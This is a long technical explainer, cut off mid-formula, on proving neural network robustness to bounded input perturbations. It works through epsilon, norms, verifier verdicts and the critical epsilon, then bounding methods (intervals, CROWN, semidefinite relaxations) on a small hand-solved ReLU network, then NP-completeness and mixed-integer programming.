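# Verifying that a neural network is robust to bounded input perturbations, and finding the epsilon at which it fails

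## What it means for a network to be robust at a given epsilon

Verifying that a neural network is robust means proving mathematically that small changes to an input cannot meaningfully change the network's output. Epsilon (ε) is the size of the largest change the proof must cover. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, takes a trained network, one input and a value of ε, and tries to rule out every harmful change up to that size at once. This usually works when ε is tiny and fails at some point as ε grows. It can fail because a harmful change exists, because the proof method is too imprecise, or because the computer runs out of time.

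Most of the work concerns classifiers, which are functions f that take a list x of n numbers and return one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The usual small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28×28 greyscale images, which gives n = 784 and ten scores. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. In verification that function is most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, t). A ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear, and its scores are linear functions of the input as long as no unit switches between zero and positive output.

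The need for proof dates to 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely perceptible changes to images made networks misclassify them. They named the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, and theorists are still studying the reasons, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

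Random testing almost entirely misses the small changes that make a network fail. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues drove accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. Testing with deliberate attacks is better, but the result depends on the attack. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) retrained a network on adversarial examples from one algorithm. The network was then more robust when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with a more accurate one.

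### The property in formulas

Let x be an input whose correct class is c. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within ε of x:

B_ε(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x′) = f_c(x′) − max_{j≠c} f_j(x′)

The network is locally robust at x, for this ε, if

m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B_ε(x).

Suppose an image of a 7 scores 6.1 for "7", 4.8 for "1" and lower for every other class, so its margin is 1.3. If some image in the ball scores 5.0 for "7" and 5.2 for "1", its margin is −0.2, and this counterexample proves that the network is not robust at that ε. Some definitions use the predicted class instead of the correct one. The two definitions agree when the network classifies the original input correctly. When it misclassifies the input, the margin for the correct class is negative before any perturbation,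 so under the correct-class definition the network is not robust there at any ε.

"Local" means that the property concerns one input, but the ball around that input contains far too many points to check one by one. If a 784-pixel image has no pure black or pure white pixels and each pixel can move by at most one grey level out of 255, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. A verifier has to reason about all of them together. It can treat the rival classes separately, though, because the margin is positive exactly when c scores higher than each of them. In *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for specifying network properties, each MNIST image produces nine queries, one for each wrong digit.

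Some networks output a quantity, such as a steering angle, where there is no wrong label to detect. Someone then has to decide how much change is too much. With a tolerance δ, the property becomes

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ in B_ε(x).

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses a condition of this kind. The condition holds exactly when δ − (f(x′) − f(x)) and δ + (f(x′) − f(x)) are both nonnegative for every x′ in the ball, so a tool that can bound a classifier's margin from below can handle it with two such bounds. The tolerance δ is a second number to report alongside ε, because a looser δ can raise the ε at which the property fails even when the network and input stay the same.

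### Epsilon needs a norm

The length ‖x′ − x‖ has several possible meanings, and each gives a ball of a different shape.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ0 "norm" counts the pixels that change, by whatever amount. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double its length.)

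Here is what they give for some changes to a 28×28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 784 |
| Every pixel by one grey level (1/255) | 0.004 | 0.11 | 784 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five pixels from black to white | 1 | 2.24 | 5 |

The 8.4 in the first row is √784 × 0.3, or 28 × 0.3. So "robust at epsilon 0.3" has a definite meaning only for a specified norm. In ℓ∞, every pixel can change by 0.3 at the same time. In ℓ2, one pixel can change by 0.3, or all of them by about 0.011, which is less than three grey levels. In ℓ0, no pixel can change, because ℓ0 counts the changed pixels and 0.3 is less than one.

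A proof of robustness in one norm also gives a guarantee in the other, though sometimes at a smaller radius. For any change r to n numbers, ‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖2 ≤ √n ‖r‖∞. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.3 therefore lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, and a proof for the ℓ∞ ball covers both. In the other direction, an ℓ2 proof needs a radius of 0.3√n to guarantee robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, which is 8.4 when n = 784.

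Measured distances also depend on the norm. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) searched for the nearest image to each of ten MNIST images that a small network would assign to each of the nine wrong digits. The closest they found were on average 0.061 away in ℓ∞ and 7.492 away in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. Szegedy and colleagues had measured the root mean square change per pixel, which for MNIST is the ℓ2 length divided by 28. Their figure of 0.058 for one MNIST network corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.6.

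The ℓ∞ ball is the most common choice in verification. It is convenient because it is a box, in which each coordinate ranges independently from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) passes the ball to verifiers as a pair of inequalities per coordinate. The ℓ0 ball is much harder to handle because the verifier must consider every choice of pixels. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) note in *FocusBranch* that a 28×28 image has about 2.4 × 10^12 such choices at ε = 5.

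### Epsilon needs an input scale

Multiplying all the inputs by a constant multiplies ε by the same constant, except under ℓ0, which counts changed pixels. MNIST files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most researchers divide these by 255, and on the resulting scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 is 76.5 grey levels. Bastani and colleagues kept the original scale and used ε = 20, which is about 0.078 on the scale from 0 to 1.

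Many training scripts also subtract the average MNIST pixel value, 0.1307, and divide by the standard deviation, 0.3081. The subtraction shifts x and x′ equally, so it does not change ε, but the division turns an ε of 0.3 into about 0.97. It is easy to enter ε = 0.3 by mistake for a network that expects normalised inputs, in which case the verifier checks only 0.3 × 0.3081 ≈ 0.092 on the pixel scale, or about 24 grey levels. It may well find a correct proof, but for a ball less than a third as wide as intended. It is safer to make the normalisation the first layer of the network, so that ε stays in pixel units. This is possible because normalisation only multiplies by and adds constants.

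Part of the ball usually falls outside the valid range of pixel values, here [0, 1]. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, keep only the part inside that range, a step called clipping. At ε = 0.3, a clipped black pixel can range over [0, 0.3] instead of [−0.3, 0.3], and a pixel at 0.9 over [0.6, 1] instead of [0.6, 1.2]. Most of an MNIST image is black, so clipping halves the range of most coordinates. On normalised inputs the limits also move, to about −0.42 and 2.82.

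A robustness proof over the full ball still holds after clipping to valid pixel values, because the clipped ball lies inside the full one. But a counterexample in the full ball may have a pixel at −0.1, which no real image has, so it refutes only the unclipped property. Two groups can therefore correctly reach different answers for the same network, image, norm and ε if only one of them clips.

Clipping also limits how large ε can usefully be. At ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞, the ball around every image contains the grey image with all pixels at 0.5. The network can assign that image to only one class, so two images from different classes cannot both be robust at 0.5.

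### Three verdicts

A verifier returns "verified" if it finds a proof of robustness, "falsified" if it finds a counterexample, and "undecided" if it finds neither. The names vary by tool. Many tools phrase the query as a search for a counterexample, so they return SAT (satisfiable) when a counterexample exists and UNSAT when the network is robust.

The scoring in the annual competition for these tools gives an idea of how the field values each verdict. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for a timeout, an error or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. This is reasonable because anyone can check a counterexample by running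 the network on it once, while a proof covers infinitely many inputs.

A method can leave a query undecided for two reasons. It can finish with bounds too loose to prove a property that is in fact true, which *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state. Or it can reach its time limit during a search that might have succeeded later. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allowed 45 seconds of searching per query and reported unfinished queries as unknown. These made up 1% of queries on MNIST and 5% on TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft. Neither kind of undecided result is evidence that a counterexample exists.

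A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" when a counterexample exists, and complete if it always reaches "verified" or "falsified" when given enough time. Either property is easy to get without the other. A program that always answers "undecided" is sound but not complete. A program that runs an attack and reports "verified" whenever the attack fails is complete, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World*, but it is not sound, because attacks can miss counterexamples.

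Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some queries undecided. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can settle more of them if the limit is extended.

### One critical epsilon for each input

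If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every input within ε₁ of x is also within ε₂ of it, so the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Clipping does not disturb this, since it cuts both balls with the same set. Two things follow:

- If the network is robust at ε₂, it is robust at ε₁.
- A counterexample at ε₁ is also a counterexample at ε₂.

Robustness at a fixed input is therefore monotone in ε. Once lost, it never comes back at a larger value. Each input that the network classifies correctly has a single switching point, the critical epsilon:

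ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x′ in B_ε(x) has m(x′) ≤ 0 }

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound of the failing values of ε. Bastani and colleagues gave an equivalent definition, called pointwise robustness, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) calls ε* the local robustness radius. Another common name is "minimum adversarial distortion". At ε*, the ball contains an input with a margin of exactly zero, which means two classes tie. The definition above counts a tie as a failure, while definitions that use m(x′) ≥ 0 count it as a success, but ε* is the same either way.

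A verifier's results may not be monotone in ε, even though robustness is. The verifier can time out at ε = 0.10 and then prove robustness at 0.12, perhaps because its search took a luckier path. The proof at 0.12 also proves robustness at 0.10. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues use this by running queries at several values of ε in parallel and cancelling those that another query has already answered.

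### Certified radius, critical epsilon, smallest attack

In practice ε* is often unknown, and what gets published is a number on one side of it or the other. The certified radius is the largest ε that a given method has proved safe for an input. The smallest successful attack is the distance to the nearest counterexample that anyone has found. If the method is sound, and both numbers use the same norm, scale and clipping, they can only stand in this order:

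certified radius ≤ ε* ≤ smallest attack found

The three values, in increasing order, are the largest ε the verifier has certified, the true threshold ε*, and the smallest ε at which the attack has found a counterexample. Between the certified value and ε*, the network is robust but the verifier could not prove it. Between ε* and the attack's value, a counterexample exists but the attack missed it. A stronger verifier raises the first value and a stronger attack lowers the third, but ε* is fixed by the network and the input. If the certified value exceeds the attack's, either the verifier is unsound or the two numbers use different conventions.

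Both gaps can be wide. On small MNIST networks, the bounds in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) were only a half to a third of the exact values. Tjeng and colleagues found a similar gap in ℓ∞, where a network robust at 0.1, for example, would be verifiable only to 0.05. Carlini and colleagues compared a strong attack with provably nearest counterexamples in the 38 of 90 cases that their verifier finished. The attack's average distance was 0.042, close to the true minimum's average of 0.038, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result.

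Bounding ε* on both sides takes a proof of robustness at one epsilon and a counterexample at a larger one, because neither a failed attack nor a failed proof attempt establishes a bound. Bosman and colleagues give the example of an input with a proof at 0.003 and a counterexample at 0.005, so ε* lies between those values, and the distance of 0.002 is the verification gap. Timeouts widen the gap, and they tend to occur near ε*. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports many timeouts there even with an hour for each query.

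Over a whole test set at a fixed ε, the true robust accuracy likewise lies between certified accuracy and attacked accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Attacked accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image was robust and found a robust accuracy of 95.62%. The best earlier proofs had certified 94.18%. Attacked accuracy was 95.89% under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error while staying inside the ball. Of the 10,000 test images, 144 were therefore robust but had no earlier proof, and 27 were vulnerable but missed by the attack.

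## Bounding the output with intervals and linear functions

A verifier can prove robustness by finding any positive lower bound on the margin over the perturbation ball, without computing the exact minimum. The methods in this section compute a lower bound by minimising the margin over a relaxation, a simpler, larger set that contains every value the network can take. If the bound is zero or negative, the true minimum may still be positive, so the verdict is "undecided". This is why *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classes the best-known of these methods, interval bound propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN, as sound but incomplete.

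### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how each method works and where it loses precision:

z1 = x1 + x2 − 1

z2 = x1 − x2

margin = 0.56 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

The input to verify is (0.5, 0.5), where z1 and z2 are both zero and the margin is 0.56. Within the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around this input, the two coordinates change by d1 and d2, each between −ε and ε. Then z1 = d1 + d2 and z2 = d1 − d2.

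This network has an exact answer. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, the two ReLU outputs add up to

d1 + (|d1 + d2| + |d1 − d2|)/2 = d1 + max(|d1|, |d2|).

Neither term on the right can exceed ε, and both equal ε when d1 = ε. The minimum margin is therefore 0.56 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε* = 0.28. At the point (0.78, 0.5), for example, both units output 0.28 and the two classes tie. At ε = 0.25 the minimum is 0.06, so the network is robust there. (The algebraic shortcut is special to this example; the next section reaches the same answer by splitting, which works for any ReLU network.)

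### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer from the input to the output. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. An affine layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, turns them into

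μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values appear because a weighted sum is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. ReLU never decreases, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

At the output, the margin is at least the lower limit of the correct class's score minus the highest upper limit of any other class's score. The tutorial for TorchLean, a verification library for the Lean proof assistant, gives an example with two classes. If the correct score lies in [1.2, 1.8] and the other in [0.1, 0.7], the margin is at least 0.5 and the property holds. If the intervals are [0.8, 1.4] and [0.2, 1.0], the bound is −0.2, which doesn't settle whether the property holds, because there may be no allowed input for which the correct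 score is 0.8 and the other is 1.0.

One way to get a tighter bound on the margin is to merge the final affine layer with the subtraction of the scores before applying the interval rule, as Gowal and colleagues do. Suppose the two scores are 2h and h, for a hidden value h between 1 and 3. Bounding the scores separately gives the intervals [2, 6] and [1, 3], which only guarantee a margin of at least −1. Merging first simplifies the margin to 2h − h = h, which is at least 1.

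For the worked network, which is already in this merged form, the steps are:

1. The inputs have centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius (ε, ε).
2. Both z1 and z2 have centre 0 and radius ε + ε = 2ε. (The minus sign in z2 disappears in |W|.)
3. Both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2ε].
4. The margin is at least 0.56 − 2ε − 2ε = 0.56 − 4ε.

This bound is positive only below ε = 0.14, half the true threshold. It assumes that z1 and z2 can both reach 2ε at once. That would require d1 = 2ε and d2 = 0, so at ε = 0.25 the first coordinate would have to be 1, but the ball extends only to 0.75. When the method reduces z1 and z2 to separate intervals, it loses the information that they depend on the same two inputs.

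IBP is attractive because it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. On ordinary networks the bounds can be very loose, and they usually get looser with depth because the radii add up and never cancel. Gowal and colleagues showed that a network can be trained to keep its bounds tight, as a later section explains.

Such adaptation has a limit, however. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so an ideal classifier is robust at every ε below 1. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, is such a classifier. But around 0, interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to equal ε at once, so its lower bound on the output is 1 − 2ε, which proves robustness only for ε below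 0.5.

A better-designed network might do better than this one, but Mirman and colleagues proved that intervals cannot certify any feed-forward ReLU network, of any depth or architecture, all the way to 1. A network certified to 1 would have to be negative just below −1, positive between −1 and 1, and negative just above 1, so its output would be zero at both −1 and 1. They show, by induction over a network's operations, that if a network gives two inputs the same output, then the computed bounds for some interval strictly between those inputs include that output. Here, the bounds for some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) must include zero, so the proof fails for any ball that contains that interval. The theorem does not rule out a network that intervals can certify at 0.99.

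For networks with one hidden layer, the limit is much stricter. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. They show that if there are ⌈2/ε⌉ + 5 or more points, no one-hidden-layer network can be proved robust with intervals at radius ε around all of them. The threshold is 9 points at ε = 0.5 and 25 at ε = 0.1. Yet for any number of these points, some one-hidden-layer network is robust at every radius below 1.

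### Linear bound propagation

Linear bounds track how each neuron depends on the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a version called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly is a closely related method. Both start from limits l ≤ z ≤ u on the input z to each ReLU.

If l is at least zero, ReLU(z) is exactly z. If u is at most zero, it is exactly 0. Only when l < 0 < u, in which case the ReLU is "unstable", is there anything to approximate. CROWN then bounds it between two lines:

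αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and its error is largest at z = 0. The lower line passes through the origin and is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Weng and colleagues' earlier Fast-Lin algorithm used the upper line's slope for both lines. Choosing the lower line's slope separately raised certified radii by up to 26%.

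The method then works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU output by its lower line where the coefficient is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. The result is linear in the values entering that layer, and so also in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the substitution down to the input gives

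margin ≥ w·x + k

for some vector w and constant k. The smallest value of the right-hand side over the ball has a closed form:

w·x₀ + k − ε‖w‖_q

Here x₀ is the centre of the ball and q depends on the norm that measures the perturbation. For an ℓ∞ ball, ‖w‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, because the worst change moves every coordinate by ε in its most harmful direction. For an ℓ2 ball, ‖w‖_q is the Euclidean length of w.

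The same procedure computes the limits l and u for each neuron, with that neuron in place of the margin. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³. In 2018 this was fast enough to certify a radius for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, which it bounds with tangents and chords.

In the worked network both ReLUs are unstable, with l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so each upper line is z/2 + ε. Both ReLU outputs have a coefficient of −1 in the margin, which means that only the upper lines matter:

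margin ≥ 0.56 − (z1/2 + ε) − (z2/2 + ε)

= 0.56 − 2ε − (z1 + z2)/2

= 0.56 − 2ε − d1

The minimum is 0.56 − 3ε, at d1 = ε. This certifies the network up to an ε of about 0.187, a third larger than with intervals. The bound improves because z1 contains +d2 and z2 contains −d2, so d2 cancels in the last step.

The remaining error comes from the upper lines. When d1 = ε, the two ReLU outputs add up to 2ε, but the lines add up to 3ε. If d2 = ε as well, z1 = 2ε and its line is exact, while z2 = 0 and its line is too high by ε. If d2 = 0, z1 and z2 both equal ε and each line is too high by ε/2.

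At ε = 0.25, the true minimum margin is 0.06, so the network is robust. Intervals give a lower bound of −0.44 on the margin and linear bounds give −0.19. Because both are negative, both methods return "undecided", and a longer time limit would not help.

### What α-CROWN optimises

That calculation did not use the lower slopes, but they matter when a ReLU output has a positive coefficient, as some do in most networks. The best slope then depends on the rest of the network as well as on l and u. For example, ReLU(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2, so its minimum for z between −1 and 1 is 0. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line αz gives (α − 1/2)z, whose minimum over the same interval is −|α − 1/2|. CROWN's rule sets α = 1 and gets a lower bound of −0.5, while α = 0.5 gives the true minimum of 0.

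*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them by gradient steps to raise the lower bound, a method now called α-CROWN. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier stays sound even if the optimiser stops early or settles on a poor solution.

A linear program can instead minimise the margin exactly, subject to both lower bounds (ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z) and the upper line for every unstable neuron. When the limits l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same result as the linear program. But in α-CROWN the limits for later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones, so improving the slopes can tighten those limits too. A linear program cannot do this, because the problem would no longer be linear if l and u were variables. α-CROWN can therefore give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses unoptimised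 limits, and Xu and colleagues report that it is ten to a hundred times as fast.

For the worked network it gives 0.56 − 3ε again. No lower slope enters the bound, and the limits ±2ε are already exact.

### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

The linear program also gives 0.56 − 3ε here, so a better optimiser would not help. The two lower bounds and the upper line enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph between l and u. No method that uses convex sets and treats each ReLU separately as a function of its own z can enclose the graph more tightly.

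*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) shows that this limit applies to a large family of methods, including CROWN and DeepPoly. Some verifiers work with the dual problem instead, maximising a lower bound directly. The paper also proves that the best dual bound equals the best bound from the original relaxation, so these verifiers have the same limit.

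They also measured how much the barrier matters in practice by solving the linear programs exactly, both for the final margin and for the limits of every neuron before it. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives their results for two MNIST networks of the same size at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞. Each percentage is an upper bound on the robust error, which is 100% minus the true robust accuracy.

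| Training | Fast linear bounds | Best linear program | Exact solver, one-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% |
| To make linear bounds tight | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |

In the first row, the exact solver proved robustness for 27% of the test images that the best linear program could not certify. In the second row, the difference is under 3%, so the barrier matters far less for networks whose training accounts for the relaxation.

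Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest successful attacks, on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack. Part of that gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller perturbations that would have worked. This problem does not affect the robust-error figures, which compare only proven results.

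The bounds are loose for several reasons. Each unstable ReLU adds error, and loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones. The relaxation also allows the values entering a layer to fall anywhere in a box. In the worked network, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond, |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2ε, which has half the area of the box given by their bounds. The linear upper bounds must hold over the entire box, including corners that no input reaches.

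One way past the barrier still handles a single neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs, instead of only their weighted sum z. In the worked network this allows the bounds

ReLU(z1) ≤ ε + d2

ReLU(z2) ≤ ε − d2

which hold everywhere in the ball. They add up to 2ε, so the bound on the margin is exactly 0.56 − 2ε. In general this relaxation is not exact for a whole network, and a neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the method generates them as needed.

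Other methods bound several neurons jointly. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) names kPoly and PRIMA as strong examples. A verifier can also split the ball into smaller boxes, where linear bounds are tighter. The current tool α,β-CROWN does this when its first bound is inconclusive, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations use products of pairs of neuron values, which capture some of the dependence that separate triangles miss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of the ReLU. A number a equals ReLU(z) exactly when

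a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

The last condition forces a to be either 0 or z, and the first two require it to be the larger of the two. The last condition also contains products of variables, which make the problem hard. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and collects these variables in a matrix. A matrix of true products is always positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation keeps that requirement but drops the other conditions that make the entries true products.

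This amounts to replacing numbers with vectors and products with dot products. In the worked network, the sum of the ReLU outputs was d1 + (|d1 + d2| + |d1 − d2|)/2. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same two neurons, centred on zero, as an illustration. For numbers of size at most ε, the two absolute values add up to at most 2ε, but if d1 and d2 are perpendicular vectors of length ε, their sum and difference each have length √2ε, for a total of 2√2ε. The semidefinite bound on the margin is therefore 0.56 − (1 + √2)ε, or about 0.56 − 2.414ε. It certifies the network up to an ε of about 0.232, better than the triangles' 0.187 but short of 0.25.

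For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation, which gains an advantage only when several neurons interact. That advantage was large enough for Raghunathan and colleagues to give the first useful certificates at ε = 0.1 for a moderately sized MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. The semidefinite relaxation becomes less precise as layers are added. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) analyses its geometry and concludes that it is usually loose for multilayer networks.

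The doubly non-negative relaxation strengthens the semidefinite one by requiring the matrix entries for products of nonnegative quantities to be nonnegative. This rules out the semidefinite solution above, which assigns a value of about −0.29ε² to the product of ε + d2 and ReLU(z1) − z1, although both are nonnegative everywhere in the ball. The bound for the worked network is then about 0.56 − 2.162ε, which is enough to verify the network at ε = 0.25.

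| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies up to | Bound at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.56 − 4ε | 0.14 | −0.44 |
| CROWN, α-CROWN, linear program | 0.56 − 3ε | 0.187 | −0.19 |
| Semidefinite | 0.56 − 2.414ε | 0.232 | −0.04 |
| Doubly non-negative | 0.56 − 2.162ε | 0.259 | 0.02 |
| True minimum | 0.56 − 2ε | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (*(DNN)^2*, August 2026) tested the doubly non-negative relaxation on small networks with random weights, most with two inputs and one output. The relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two instances, while the ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper.

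The obstacle is memory and computing time. The matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so its size grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the time for each step of a standard solver grows with the cube. In the paper's scaling test, the standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each.

To fix this, they write the matrix as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose. Solving time then grew far more slowly. But the problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum. That value may lie above the relaxation's true minimum, so reporting it as a lower bound on the margin would be unsound. Each answer therefore needs a separate proof that it is the global minimum. The solver found the global minimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the type of network.

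Finding that proof currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete procedure does not yet scale. The same two-step idea is more developed for ordinary semidefinite relaxations. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports nearly exact bounds at 5 to 10 times the running time of the then-leading methods. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues leave open whether the doubly non-negative version stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

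## Settling undecided cases by splitting and exact solving

When a relaxation leaves a query undecided, a complete verifier splits the query into smaller cases that are easier to bound. In a ReLU network, the natural way to split is by whether each unit is on (output equal to input) or off (output zero). Once every unit has a fixed state, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can find the exact minimum margin over the part of the ball where those states hold. But if k units can be either on or off, there are up to 2^k cases, which is about 10^15 for k = 50.

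### Why exact verification is NP-complete

No known method avoids this growth for every network, and there may not be one. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and every problem with quickly checkable solutions can be quickly translated into it. A fast general algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all quickly. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the hardness result for local robustness to Katz and colleagues, who published it in 2017 with a verifier called Reluplex.

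Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. A "yes" answer is quick to check because, given the on/off state of every unit, a linear program can determine whether any input in the ball produces those states and a margin of zero or less.

The hardness comes from translating logic puzzles into networks. In the 3-SAT problem, one has to set true/false variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Give the network one input per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and turn the example clause into the unit

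ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

If all the inputs are 0 or 1, this unit outputs 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. The whole formula holds when the clause units add up to zero. But the inputs can also be fractions, and setting them all to 0.5 would turn off every clause unit, even for an impossible formula. To rule this out, a second output adds up, over all inputs x,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

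which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both outputs zero exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

This describes the worst case, and many instances are easy. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas in this way, with up to 100 variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all of them.

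### Why a larger epsilon makes it harder

Only unstable units, the ones whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball, add to the number of cases. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe the complexity of complete verification as exponential in the number of these units. For a given network, that number grows with ε.

Each first-layer unit becomes unstable at an ε that can be calculated exactly. Suppose a unit has weights w and its input is z₀ at the centre of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Within the ball, its input ranges from z₀ − ε‖w‖₁ to z₀ + ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the unit is unstable whenever ε exceeds |z₀|/‖w‖₁. If the worked network's centre were (0.7, 0.5), z1 and z2 would both be 0.2 and both units would be stable up to ε = 0.1. At the actual centre, (0.5, 0.5), both are zero, so the units are unstable at any positive ε. In later layers,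 the limits on each unit also widen as ε grows, both because the ball is larger and because earlier layers contribute more relaxation error.

It is possible to make a network harder to verify without changing its function at all. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) = z, which is also equal to

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

The rewritten version has two unstable units in place of one stable unit. Relusplitter, a competition benchmark, uses destabilised networks of this general kind to make harder versions of old queries.

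### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues use one such variable, δ, for each unstable unit. For a = ReLU(z) with limits l ≤ z ≤ u, they require

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ uδ

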